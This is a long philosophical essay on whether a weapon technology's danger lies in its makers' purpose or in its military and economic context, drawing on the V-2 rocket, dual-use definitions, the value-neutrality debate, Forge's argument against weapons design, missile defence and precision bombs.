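# Whether the danger of a weapon technology depends on its purpose or on the military and economic context in which it is built

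## What do "purpose", "context" and "danger" mean here?

People tend to judge whether a technology is dangerous either by its purpose or by its context, meaning the military, political and economic circumstances in which people build, sell and use it. To those who judge by purpose, a laboratory trying to make a vaccine seems safer than one trying to make a weapon, even if both handle the same virus. Those who judge by context consider a rocket programme in a country arming for war dangerous whatever its engineers hope for. Scientists rely on one view or the other when they decide which projects to join, as do governments when they license exports and companies when they choose customers. General-purpose AI makes the disagreement harder to avoid because people build it to be used for a wide range of tasks.

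"Purpose" and "context" are both looser words than they look, and "danger" is no better.

### Whose purpose?

Several people are usually involved in a technology, and they may want different things from it. Its *design purpose* is what its designers intend it to do. The *sponsor's purpose* is what those who pay for or order the work want from it. Users also have their own aims, and may never have met the designers or sponsors.

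Wernher von Braun, the leading engineer of Germany's V-2 rocket in the Second World War, came out of an amateur rocket club. The Australian War Memorial describes his stated dream as human travel into space, but the German Army, which paid for the rocket, wanted a weapon. In the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld recounts that the Gestapo arrested von Braun in March 1944, apparently for saying while drunk that Germany would probably lose the war and that the main task was to build a "spaceship". Six months later, German crews began firing the V-2 at Allied cities, chiefly London and Antwerp, killing about 5,000 people. According to the National Air and Space Museum's *Missile, Surface-to-Surface, V-2 (A-4)*, Army Ordnance called the rocket the A-4, and the Propaganda Ministry renamed it "Vengeance Weapon Two".

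The US Army then became a user of the V-2, shipping home parts for a hundred of the rockets. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Launch of a V-2 Rocket From America* (2021) reports that more than 70 flew from New Mexico between 1946 and 1952. Some carried cosmic-ray detectors, and one brought back the first evidence of the Sun's ultraviolet spectrum above the atmosphere. The Army wanted the same flights for practice with ballistic missiles.

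*Technological Understanding* (2025), a philosophy paper, separates an artefact's direct aim, which is what the artefact itself has to do, from the ultimate aim it serves. Von Braun's ultimate aim may have been spaceflight, but the direct aim of the rocket he delivered was to carry a one-ton warhead some 320 kilometres. An ultimate aim can also change while the hardware stays the same, as happened in New Mexico. Anyone forecasting harm in 1944 would have done better to consider the direct aim, because London was within range whatever von Braun hoped for.

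### Blame, prediction and rules

Arguments about purpose often mix three questions that have separate answers: whether the maker is to blame for the harm, whether the maker's aim predicts how people will use the technology, and whether a law should depend on that aim.

In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher John Forge considers whether scientists can be blamed for uses of their work that they didn't intend. His example is a scientist who works on reprocessing spent nuclear fuel to make new reactor fuel and get rid of hazardous waste, knowing that the same process can yield material for bombs. Forge, who also argues that nobody should do weapons research at all, thinks she can't disclaim responsibility for the bombs just because she never intended them. In his view, scientists are responsible for what they foresee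 as well as what they intend, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen.

Defenders of the doctrine of double effect, a principle that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, give intention more weight. They hold that it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm that it would be wrong to intend, if the good at stake is large enough and the harm is not the means to it. Suzanne Uniacke, in the same collection, finds that the doctrine fits the scientist's predicament awkwardly, because the harm depends on someone else's later choice, while in the standard cases it follows directly and almost certainly from the act. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, takes an intermediate position. An arms manufacturer who does not intend misuse may have a somewhat weaker duty to think about likely uses, but most people would say that the duty is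 still there.

None of this predicts how a technology will be used. The reprocessing scientist's intentions may bear on her guilt, but they don't change the plutonium. The philosopher of technology Don Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, uses "designer fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a technology's use from its designer's intention, by analogy with critics who look for a text's meaning in what its author had in mind. Ihde wants an account that also includes unintended uses, the properties of materials and the surrounding culture. That is a good reason to deny that intention settles use, but intention can still help predict it. Someone who knows only that an object was designed as an artillery shell can guess its use rather well, while someone who knows only that a substance was sold as fertiliser will guess most of its uses but miss the bombs. The question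 is how much knowing the purpose changes the probability of each use.

Lawmakers face a different problem, since they need a rule that officials can apply. Some treaties base their rules on purpose. Other rules ignore the maker's aim. For example, Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, points out that Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, because bomb-makers can use it. That rule makes sense whether or not anyone suspects the manufacturers. Even an aim that predicts use very well could make a poor legal test if nobody outside the laboratory could find out what it was.

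### Danger as a sum

Danger, for the purpose of comparing technologies, is expected harm. List the harmful uses and accidents that might follow from a technology, multiply the probability of each by how bad it would be, and add up the results:

danger = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where each *p* is a probability and each *h* the harm that would result. Thomas Douglas uses this arithmetic, with the benefits put in as well, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection. He imagines a scientist who is deciding whether to start a project on influenza. The results have a 0.5 chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 people, and a 0.05 chance of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000. If she does not go ahead, neither thing happens.

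| Outcome | Probability | Lives saved minus lives lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to −2,500, so on these numbers she should not pursue the project. The attack outweighs the vaccine, even though it is a tenth as likely, because it would kill twenty times as many people as the vaccine would save. The danger alone is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 expected deaths, while the expected benefit is 2,500 lives saved. Because danger is measured separately from benefits, a technology can be dangerous and still worth building if its benefits are large enough.

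The scientist's purpose, which is to make the vaccine, is not a row in this table. It affects the total only if it changes one of the probabilities or harms. To see how it might, we can split the probability of deliberate misuse into three steps: the chance that somebody wants to misuse the technology, the chance that they then get hold of it, and the chance that they can then make it work for their end. If these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 over a decade, the probability of misuse is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. If a successful misuse would kill 1,000 people, the expected harm is 10 deaths.

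Purpose can affect danger through design features, which act on the last step and on the size of the harm. Cranor and Wright, in *Influencing Software Usage*, list ways in which software designers try to steer people: they build a system to work only in certain ways, attach a licence, issue guidelines, or make the intended use the easiest one. These methods differ a good deal in strength. A licence, for example, restrains only people who are willing to follow it. Purpose can also affect danger through the choice of customer, which acts on the middle step. Douglas argues that an arms maker ought to weigh misuse when deciding whether to sell to certain kinds of buyer. The sponsor often makes that decision, whatever the engineers would prefer.

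Context most clearly affects the first step, by influencing who wants the technology and when. If a war raises the chance of that step from 0.2 to 0.8, expected deaths rise from 10 to 40, even though the device is unchanged. A lock that halves the chance of making the device work would prevent 5 expected deaths without the war and 20 with it. Because the steps multiply, the value of a careful design depends on the circumstances, and there may be no single figure for how much purpose matters.

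Context also includes the possibility, raised by Douglas, that somebody else will produce the same result anyway. In that case, the danger a scientist adds by going ahead is the difference between the total danger with her work and the total danger without it. That difference could be small even where the total is enormous.

Douglas discusses the method's known weaknesses. The probabilities are often guesses. People tend to underrate harms that fall on very large numbers of people, and counting lives leaves out other losses, such as the privacy that everyone loses to security measures after an attack. An expected value also doesn't show the spread of outcomes. Suppose that a finding has an even chance of a good use worth 100 and, independently, an even chance of a bad use worth −100. Publishing it has an expected value of zero, the same as not publishing, but carries a one-in-four chance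 of ending up at −100. A cautious person might reasonably refuse to publish. Douglas would keep the calculation as a starting point and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why. One departure he considers is giving less weight to harms that the agent did not intend. That may be right as a view about what the agent should do or answer for, but it doesn't change the expected number of deaths.

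### Dual use

Many of the technologies in dispute are *dual use*, meaning that they can serve both a legitimate purpose and a harmful or military one. The term was in print by 1993, in a US Office of Technology Assessment report on weapons of mass destruction. Arms-control specialists commonly use it for things with both civilian and military uses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) records this narrow sense and a broader one, which covers any harmful secondary use that the developers did not intend.

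The two senses diverge when a military use does some good. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) describe a quantum brain scanner that checks service personnel for blast injuries. They conclude that nobody can judge a technology morally just from where its developers worked or who funded them, and that the context of use matters more. A technology's use can also change. In an example from *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a system designed to find vulnerable people in an emergency may later be used in policing to pick out "suspicious" behaviour, without anyone having weaponised it.

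Some definitions depend entirely on intent. *Thorny Roses* (2023), which deals with language-processing research, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work that its developers did without harmful intent. This excludes careless misuse and cases like the V-2, whose sponsor wanted a weapon from the start. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, groups the rival positions by whether they locate the problem in the properties of the item, the intentions of individuals, or the social relations between the people who make, exchange and use it. He favours the social view, though his version also requires that the item lend itself to harm and that somebody intend to misuse it.

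Forge builds context into his definition of dual use because almost anything could be used to do harm. People can stab each other with scissors, or make an improvised bomb from nails, batteries and mobile phones. If the mere possibility of misuse were enough, he writes, the category would be "unmanageably large" and no regulator could control what was in it. He therefore counts an item, whether knowledge, a technology or an artefact, as dual use if there is a high enough risk that someone will design or produce a weapon with it, or a great enough threat that someone will put it into an improvised weapon. In both cases, making weapons must not have been the item's primary purpose.

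*Risk* here means the likelihood that the item will lead to a weapon, which is narrower than danger. *Threat* means that some group intends the bad use, and its level depends on how likely the group is to succeed. Threats vary with time and place. Forge observes that car bombs were a smaller threat in Northern Ireland in 2009 than ten years before, and presumably no threat in Iceland. A pair of scissors is dual use between the airport security gate and the baggage hall, but not afterwards. The remaining factor is *value*, the judgement that a given use is bad. Forge counts all weapons innovation as bad, including what friendly states do for their own defence, and admits that he assumes this in his definition without arguing for it.

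In Forge's definition of dual use, purpose only determines which items qualify. Stocks of nerve gas do not qualify because they have no good use, yet they are plainly dangerous, so the label does not measure how much harm to expect.

Forge's main example, which he takes from the British Medical Association, is a technique for spraying a bacterium that controls gypsy moths. The same technique could spread a pathogen that kills people. If no group has both the skill and the wish to misuse it, the bad use is possible in theory, but by Forge's definition the technique is not yet dual use. If a state weapons laboratory takes an interest in the underlying research, there is a risk and the technique qualifies, at least for those who share Forge's view that the laboratory's work is bad. An official who regarded that work as legitimate defence might not list the technique as dual use. If engineers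 then refine the method until adapting it takes very little work, it could come within reach of a terrorist group. The risk then depends on whether the group can obtain the technique and the tools, and the threat depends on whether it would use the result.

At every stage the designers wanted to kill moths. The classification changed because other people's abilities and wishes, which are hard to observe, changed. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity uses a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work whose direct and serious misuse one can reasonably anticipate. But *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* concedes that it is hard to know how a piece of knowledge might serve an attacker without unusual insight into the attacker's plans. The sprayer's designers can still choose whom they sell to and how much of the method they publish. Forge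 thinks the publishing decision matters more. A regulator who lets one shipment through can stop the next, but nobody can withdraw knowledge of how to make a weapon once it is published.

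## Does a technology carry its maker's purpose?

After a technology is built, its makers' purpose can keep affecting events only if something about the technology preserves that purpose. Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about whether anything can. Defenders of the *value-neutrality thesis* claim that only the uses of a technology are good or bad, never the technology itself. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly gave the example of a hammer, which can build a house or crush someone's skull. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes him alongside the mathematician Hannah Fry, who says that people invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and now use it to deliver pizzas.

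Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis that technology is neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their usual reason is that people develop technologies to reach particular goals, so an artefact ends up much better suited to some goals than to others. Kroes and Verbeek describe another objection, from traditional ethics, in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. If only people and their acts can be judged morally, then calling a gun neutral is as confused as calling it bad. This dispute is about value, so it doesn't always bear directly on danger. Someone could accept the objection from traditional ethics and still ask whether having a gun in the house makes a killing more likely.

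### Pitt's argument

The philosopher Joseph Pitt has given the most explicit defence of neutrality. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. Artefacts carry values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So either artefacts carry no values, or they carry them only in a trivial sense.

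Pitt's main example is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. The planner Robert Moses allegedly chose their height so that buses could not pass under them, which would have kept many Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but philosophers on both sides still use it. Pitt imagines looking at the blueprint of an overpass. An arrow marks the height, but the height is a number like the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to single it out as a human value. In the finished structure he finds only "bricks and stones and pavement".

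Pitt also argues that one object can mean different things to different people. A university's president may see its football stadium as a source of prestige, while the players see a step towards a professional career. Effects can also differ from intentions. If bus makers had responded to the low bridges by selling lower buses, passengers would have reached the beach. Pitt offers this as a reason to doubt that the bridges carry Moses's values, but it also matters for prediction, because the bridges' effects depended partly on how bus makers responded.

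Miller rejects Pitt's requirement that a value must be identifiable to be present in a technology. He says values in technology often work because people don't notice them. For example, high bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, but many passers-by just see a bench. He also describes a blind woman who admires excellence in archery but cannot recognise a good archer. Heyndels thinks neither example refutes the requirement. Somebody could still identify a value that most people overlook, and the blind woman might learn a good deal from the way an archer talks or how long each shot takes. To refute Pitt, Miller would need a value that nobody could identify, and he doesn't offer one.

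He responds more convincingly to Pitt's claim that values cannot be studied empirically, because he proposes a test. In his view, an artefact carries a value if it has a value-laden function, if certain physical features are necessary to perform that function effectively, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. He applies the test to the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, drawing on a study by the philosopher Eric Katz. These furnaces had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, so that bodies could be burned faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different bodies separate, because no funerals were going to be held.

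Only machinery that makes sense for a single purpose passes the test. The V-2 rocket's warhead presumably would pass, but its motor would not, because an engine that can lift a ton of explosive can also lift cosmic-ray detectors. Most of the disputed technologies also make sense for more than one purpose.

Miller also points to design documents that list values, and to danger signs, whose shape and reflective surface help to keep drivers safe. Heyndels replies that a defender of neutrality can accept all this and still insist that the metal and paint are neutral with respect to the message. He thinks Pitt's real mistake is to treat an artefact as only a physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but not whether it is a bad hammer. That judgment requires the idea of a function, and an artefact's function usually depends on what people made it for or use it for.

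Researchers routinely identify functions. Anthropologists can find that a totem pole strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even though nobody in the tribe intends or recognises this effect. Historians may disagree about what Moses wanted, but they argue from sources, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such questions can't be studied empirically. Because intentions can be judged morally, Heyndels concludes that an artefact can carry a value when its makers' aim and most of its later uses deserve the same moral judgement. An artefact can also go against a value without anyone intending it, as did a Hewlett-Packard camera that became notorious in 2009 for tracking a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

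I think this is enough to defeat Pitt's argument, although it establishes less than it may seem to.

Heyndels reads Pitt as claiming that artefacts *cannot* carry values. A single possible counterexample, such as the gas chambers, refutes that claim, but it doesn't show how many other artefacts carry values. Which value an artefact carries depends on its actual use as well as its design, so an observer has to know how people use it before identifying the value, and therefore can't use the value to predict the use.

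Pitt's fallback argument is that values enter every human decision, so finding them in decisions about bridges is trivial. Miller replies that objects last. New York's subway has many staircases, few lifts and narrow platforms, and making it accessible to disabled people now would mean digging up much of it and moving water mains and cables. Officials who would never choose such a design today are stuck with it. This matters for prediction, because a design decision can go on causing harm long after the designers are dead. But it is the stairs and platforms that have lasted, and they would exclude the same passengers whether the builders had wanted to exclude them or had not thought about them.

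### A suitcase with and without a bomb

One can give up Pitt's premises and keep most of his conclusion. In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) describe a strong neutrality thesis, on which artefacts are never moral agents, are never responsible for their effects and never affect the moral evaluation of an action. They defend a weak version, on which artefacts are still never agents or responsible for their effects, but can affect how we should judge an action.

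Peterson and Spahn give the example of a terrorist who wants to kill ten million people with a small atomic bomb hidden in a suitcase. In one possible world, he presses the button and the bomb goes off. In another, he presses it with the same intention, but there is no bomb in the suitcase and nothing happens. Peterson and Spahn think that anyone who gives consequences some moral weight must judge the two acts differently, and that the strong thesis is therefore false. Someone who judges acts only by what the agent expected might call both acts equally wrong.

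The example is less controversial when applied to danger. The terrorist's intention is the same in both worlds, so the whole difference of ten million deaths comes from the bomb. If we instead kept the bomb and replaced the terrorist with a man who would never press the button, the whole difference would come from the man. Peterson and Spahn still call artefacts "neutral tools". A bomb can be both neutral in their sense and extremely dangerous, so an engineer who accepts the weak thesis may have excellent reasons not to build one.

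Peterson and Spahn also criticise Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers, who hold that artefacts are morally relevant because they change which actions are open to people and how attractive those actions are. They imagine that engineers invent a source of safe, clean energy that we somehow know nobody will ever use, and argue that the invention has not made anything better. That seems right, but forecasters never have such certainty. The expected harm from a new way to kill depends on the chance that somebody will use it, which is rarely zero. It therefore makes sense to keep track of new options even if only actions are good or bad.

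Believing that technology is neutral may affect what people build. Pitt worries that denying neutrality lets people blame machines for their own choices. Miller replies that arms dealers also avoid blame by asserting neutrality, claiming that they merely supply tools. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work and thought that technology's apparent neutrality had left them without scruples. Speer had reasons to present the regime's crimes as a problem of technology, so his account is weak evidence, but the effect he describes is plausible.

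### Purpose fixed at birth

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes give the designer's intention a much larger role. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, explains their view using a sea dyke and a kitchen knife. People build dykes for safety, and keeping the sea out can hardly be separated from keeping people safe. A knife's function is to cut, and although cutting food may serve someone's health, health is not part of the knife's function or design specification.

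On this view, an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and its designed properties can contribute to the value under the right conditions, so intention is necessary but not sufficient. Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish between the value designers intend, the value the artefact embodies and the value it realises in use. For example, a dyke that nobody maintains might embody safety but provide little of it.

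The philosopher Michael Klenk has raised two objections, which Tollon endorses. One is that a designer's intentions cannot be inferred from the object, since different aims can lead to the same design. Written records help where they survive, but even then two devices could embody different values although no examination of them could tell them apart. This could happen if one engineer designed a device and recorded her aims, and another made an exact copy for a quite different purpose and recorded his.

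In the copying case, the two devices are equally dangerous if the same people get hold of them under the same circumstances. The second engineer's purpose can affect the danger only through what he does, such as altering the design or choosing the buyers.

Klenk's other objection is that if the designers' intentions fixed an artefact's value, the artefact could never acquire a new value, because nobody can go back and change those intentions. It could only lose its original value, if it could no longer serve it. This fits badly with the way people adopt objects for new purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a use the designer never intended can become so common that people forget the original function.

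Heyndels tries to answer this objection by counting users' intentions as well as designers'. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to kill people, but that became one of the uses that help explain why dynamite continued to exist. If later uses can outweigh the original aim, an artefact's value can change. Artefacts can then still carry values, but the designer no longer determines which ones.

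### What an object makes easy

Klenk's own proposal starts from what an object enables people to do. An *affordance*, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is an action that an object's features make easy for a given user. In Tollon's example, a desk affords writing to an adult human and shelter to an animal. The affordance depends on the object and the user, not on what the carpenter had in mind. Klenk holds that an artefact carries a value when it affords an action that we have reason to welcome or oppose. This account avoids both objections to van de Poel and Kroes, because we can often find out what an object enables without knowing anyone's intentions, and what it enables can change when its users or their circumstances do.

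The affordance account has its own problem, because almost every object makes some harm possible. With enough time and determination, a person could kill someone with a spoon. Forge had the same problem with scissors when he defined dual use, and Klenk's solution is similar to his. Klenk proposes asking how many people an object would enable to do the harmful thing, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. A spoon scores very low on these questions and an assault rifle scores high.

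Tollon adds that affordances differ in "force", or how strongly they prompt an action in creatures with our psychology. He says that an AK-47 and a handgun both afford killing, but the AK-47 does so with more force because its designers wanted it to be as lethal as possible. A small handgun, he says, might be argued to be only for self-defence. But the designers' purpose isn't needed to explain the difference. If the AK-47 is more lethal, that is because of its range and rate of fire, and it would be just as lethal if its designers had wanted only to protect their families. A handgun is also easier to hide, so in a crowded street it may make killing easier than a rifle does.

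The general idea that design changes behaviour has better evidence. Tollon cites a 37% increase in participation among eligible private-sector workers in Britain when workplace pensions changed from opt-in to opt-out. The people who changed the default intended that result, but a default set by mistake would presumably have had a similar effect. Peterson and Spahn take an example of an unintended effect from Peter-Paul Verbeek, who describes how revolving doors meant to keep out the wind also prevented people in wheelchairs from entering.

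Ihde's warning against the "designer fallacy", inferring a technology's use from its designer's intention, fits this approach. One of his examples, which Peterson and Spahn discuss, compares a fountain pen with a word processor. The pen is slow, so the writer has time to think over a sentence, while the word processor makes it easy to go back and change single words. The pen can influence prose style even if its designer never thought about it. Users also play a part, as the telephone illustrates. Peterson and Spahn say that its inventor designed it for people who were hard of hearing, and it became a device for nearly everyone.

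Such examples can't show how often people use a technology in ways its maker didn't intend, because philosophers choose surprising cases and leave out ordinary ones, such as hammers used to drive nails.

### Predicting use

Pitt locates all values in people, so a forecaster who followed him would mostly study users. That isn't enough, because two equally murderous people can differ enormously in what they are able to do, as the suitcase example shows. A forecaster who followed van de Poel and Kroes would read the design brief and check whether the object could do what its designers wanted. This should work well for a sea dyke, which has few other uses, but badly for dynamite. A forecaster who held the affordance view would study the object together with its likely users. On this view, design features can make a use more likely whatever the designer intended.

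The effect can be large. In the earlier example of deliberate misuse, the chances of somebody wanting the technology, obtaining it and making it work were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and the expected harm was 10 deaths. Suppose the engineers simplify the controls to help honest customers, and this raises the chance of making it work to 0.3. Expected deaths rise to 30. If the simpler device also leads more people to think of misusing it, and the chance of somebody wanting to do so rises from 0.2 to 0.3, expected deaths rise to 45, though the engineers' purpose has stayed the same throughout.

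Purpose is still useful evidence when a device's features are hard to inspect. Someone who could examine the device completely, and who knew who would have it and in what circumstances, would learn little more about its danger from the designers' intentions. Few people know that much, so a buyer or an inspector may reasonably use the designers' aims to infer what they probably built in and left out. If weapons are unique in being made to harm, their purpose should be an unusually good guide to their features. Anyone who calls AI violent by design, however, would need to say which features make violence easier.

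Knowing all of a technology's features may not be enough to tell whether it adds to danger. Tollon describes how NATO aircraft over Kosovo flew above 15,000 feet to avoid enemy fire, and one crew mistook a refugee convoy for Serbian tanks and bombed it. A drone could have flown lower because it had no pilot on board to protect, and its operators could have identified the target more carefully. But distance also removes a soldier's fear of being killed and weakens the resistance to killing, which makes strikes easier to carry out. Removing the pilot from the aircraft could therefore mean fewer civilian deaths per strike but more strikes. Which effect is larger depends on who operates the drones, what orders they have and what war they are fighting.

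## Can a good purpose justify designing a weapon?

Many people who design weapons want to protect somebody. Their country may be under attack, or they may hope a new weapon will deter an attack. John Forge argues that no such aim can justify designing weapons. In the *Foreword* to a 2021 journal issue on military technology, the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus writes that few people have done more than Forge to explore the question. He notes that philosophers have written a great deal about when war is just but have paid little attention to weapons themselves, apart from nuclear weapons.

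Forge's main example is the AK-47 assault rifle, which Mikhail Kalashnikov invented in 1946. Forge recounts in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007) that North Vietnamese soldiers carried it against American forces, Soviet soldiers carried it in Afghanistan, and al-Qaeda fighters used it in Iraq. He is willing to count North Vietnam's war as a just defence of its homeland, but not the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and he thinks almost nobody would defend shooting Shia civilians in Iraq. Kalashnikov made a similar distinction in 2006, when he told *The Times*, "I don't worry when my guns are used for national liberation or defence." Seeing the guns kill peaceful people distressed him, and he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country's interests.

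The rifles used in Vietnam have presumably rusted, but people still use Kalashnikov's design. Factories in at least ten countries have made the rifle, and manufacturers in many others have copied it, producing tens of millions. The difference between a weapon and its design is central to Forge's case. A designer produces knowledge that other people can use long after the war she had in mind.

### Forge's argument

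Put together from several of his works, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong knowingly to provide the means to harm people, unless the harm is justified. Forge calls this the *means principle*.
3. The purpose of a weapon is to harm, so anyone who designs one knowingly provides the means to harm.
4. Designing a weapon is therefore wrong unless the designer has good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Governments usually claim this by appealing to defence and deterrence, which Forge calls the *standard justification*.
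5. Her reason must come either from the nature of the weapon (an *ahistorical* justification) or from the circumstances in which people will use it (a *historical* one).
6. No weapon is limited by its nature to good uses.
7. A design outlasts the circumstances that prompted it, and the designer cannot know who will use it later or for what.
8. So nobody can justify designing a weapon.

Forge agrees that the rule against harming doesn't apply directly to a weapons researcher, whose experiments and calculations hurt nobody in the laboratory. He adds the means principle, which is about supplying the means to harm, because she might otherwise say that the rule has nothing to do with her.

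Suzanne Uniacke, writing about dual-use research rather than weapons design, defends a similar view in Rappert and Selgelid's collection. She thinks we are responsible for what another person does if we can reasonably foresee it and give them the means or opportunity. For example, even a careful bartender can be almost certain that some customer will eventually drive home drunk, and should consider this before accepting the job. But Uniacke calls the duty not to provide the means of harm strong, not absolute, and she doesn't conclude that everyone should refuse to work as a bartender.

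Jai Galliott, who has worked on military ethics for armed forces in Australia and abroad, objects that Forge's reasoning would rule out far too much. Cars also kill people, but we regulate cars and drivers rather than forbid engineers to design new cars. David Resnik made much the same objection in a review of one of Forge's books. Forge answers both in an exchange with Galliott, *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), by distinguishing three kinds of purpose. An artefact's primary purpose is what it is designed to do. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when an assault rifle stops a fight because everybody knows it can kill. A secondary purpose is accidental, such as using the rifle's barrel to hold a flower.

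Forge says that designers are only ever responsible for the primary purpose of what they design. A terrorist who drives a truck into a crowd is using it for a secondary purpose, so the truck's designer is not to blame. Forge claims that weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

This works for trucks, but it leaves the status of some other military work unclear. Forge counts Robert Watson-Watt, the British pioneer of radar, as a weapons researcher. The primary purpose of radar is to detect aircraft. It helped British pilots shoot down bombers, but so did the telephones that connected the radar stations to the airfields, and nobody designed either of them to kill. Forge's definition of weapons research includes the communications equipment that armed forces need to use their weapons, even though the primary purpose of that equipment isn't to harm. Forge would therefore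 need to explain how closely a component must be connected to killing before its designer has to justify it.

The distinction between purposes also explains why Forge gives designers no separate credit for deterrence. A weapon deters only because it can harm, so a designer who provides the means to deter also provides the means to harm. Deterrence is also a relationship between particular states, and it can end while the weapons remain. NATO's nuclear forces, which included cruise missiles, helped deter the Warsaw Pact's armies. After the Cold War, Forge writes, the United States rearmed its cruise missiles and used them in the Gulf Wars.

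### Is any weapon defensive by nature?

The designer of a weapon that nobody could use for aggression would not have to predict who would own it. Forge thinks no such weapon exists, and his main example is missile defence. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles, which critics soon called "Star Wars". Reagan apparently wanted to protect Americans from a Soviet first strike. By all accounts, Forge says, the Soviet leadership saw the proposal as an offensive plan. If the United States attacked first and destroyed most Soviet missiles on the ground, the system would only have to stop the few left.

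An imperfect missile shield might worry an opponent even if it is meant for defence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the Soviet Union has 10,000 warheads and the shield stops 90% of those fired. If the Soviet Union fires everything first, 1,000 warheads get through and the United States is destroyed despite the shield. If the United States fires first and destroys 95% of the Soviet warheads, 500 remain, and the shield lets through 50. That would still be a catastrophe, but a ruthless planner might think the country could survive it. The shield would then make an American attack more tempting without offering much protection against a Soviet one. Such worries helped persuade both governments to limit missile defences by treaty in 1972.

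Forge's general point is that aggressors have to defend themselves too. When Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973, anti-aircraft missiles protected its advancing troops. The missiles helped the attack even though they look about as defensive as a weapon can, since they only shoot down attacking aircraft.

Diplomats had already tried to apply the distinction to whole arsenals. At the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in February 1932, about sixty states discussed abolishing or limiting offensive weapons while keeping defensive ones. In April the conference asked its land, naval and air commissions which weapons were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

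The experts could not agree on which weapons were offensive. Britain and the United States, which had the largest battle fleets, objected to submarines but did not regard battleships as offensive. Several states with weaker navies said the opposite. German delegates argued that the offensive weapons were the ones the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to have. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end you are looking at. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference never produced a treaty.

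Some of the delegates' disagreement about submarines was plainly self-interest, but all of it may not have been. A submarine is a much greater threat to an island that imports its food than to a country that can bring food in by rail, so the delegates could each have been right about the danger to their own country.

Still, Forge's argument is limited, because even if an aggressor can find a use for any weapon, some weapons may help defenders much more. A concrete bunker can protect an invader's flank, but it is usually more useful to the country under attack. Political scientists who study the balance between offence and defence work with such differences of degree. A designer who makes a weapon less useful for attack has probably made it less dangerous, even though she can't make it harmless. Forge sets this aside because he is looking for a weapon that it would be right to design in any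 circumstances, and a weapon that is merely less useful for attack doesn't meet that standard.

### Weapons that spare civilians

A designer might instead try to make weapons that kill fewer bystanders. Forge grants that guided bombs and cruise missiles hit their targets more reliably than unguided bombs. He imagines a militarily important bridge near a hospital. An attacker will prefer a guided bomb whether the aim is to destroy the bridge and spare the hospital or to destroy the hospital.

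Forge is right that accuracy doesn't make a bomb humane by nature. Whether it reduces civilian deaths overall is a different question, and the answer depends on the mix of users. Suppose that the two kinds of bomb hit the hospital this often:

| What the attacker is aiming at | Unguided bomb hits the hospital | Guided bomb hits the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 20% of strikes | 2% of strikes |
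| The hospital | 30% of strikes | 90% of strikes |

Let *q* be the share of strikes aimed at the hospital. Guidance then prevents an average of 0.18 × (1 − *q*) hits per strike and adds 0.6 × *q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 0.23. If one strike in twenty is aimed at the hospital, guidance prevents many more hits than it adds, but if one in three is, it does more harm than good, even though the designer's wish to spare civilians is the same.

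Governments seem to differ in how they use accurate weapons. According to The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, liberal democracies often combine such weapons with legal review and measures to limit civilian harm, while autocratic regimes use them to pressure a society. Autocrats have less to fear from voters, courts or reporters when civilians die.

Attackers who don't want to hit civilians sometimes do so anyway. *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* describes how American aircraft twice attacked Red Cross warehouses during the war in Afghanistan. The missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them, but the people who chose the targets had made a mistake. Amos Fox, who warns of a "Precision Paradox", cites two satellite-guided bombs that the US Air Force dropped in April 2003 on the home of Ali Hassan al-Majid, Saddam Hussein's cousin,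 known as "Chemical Ali". He survived, and American forces captured him that August.

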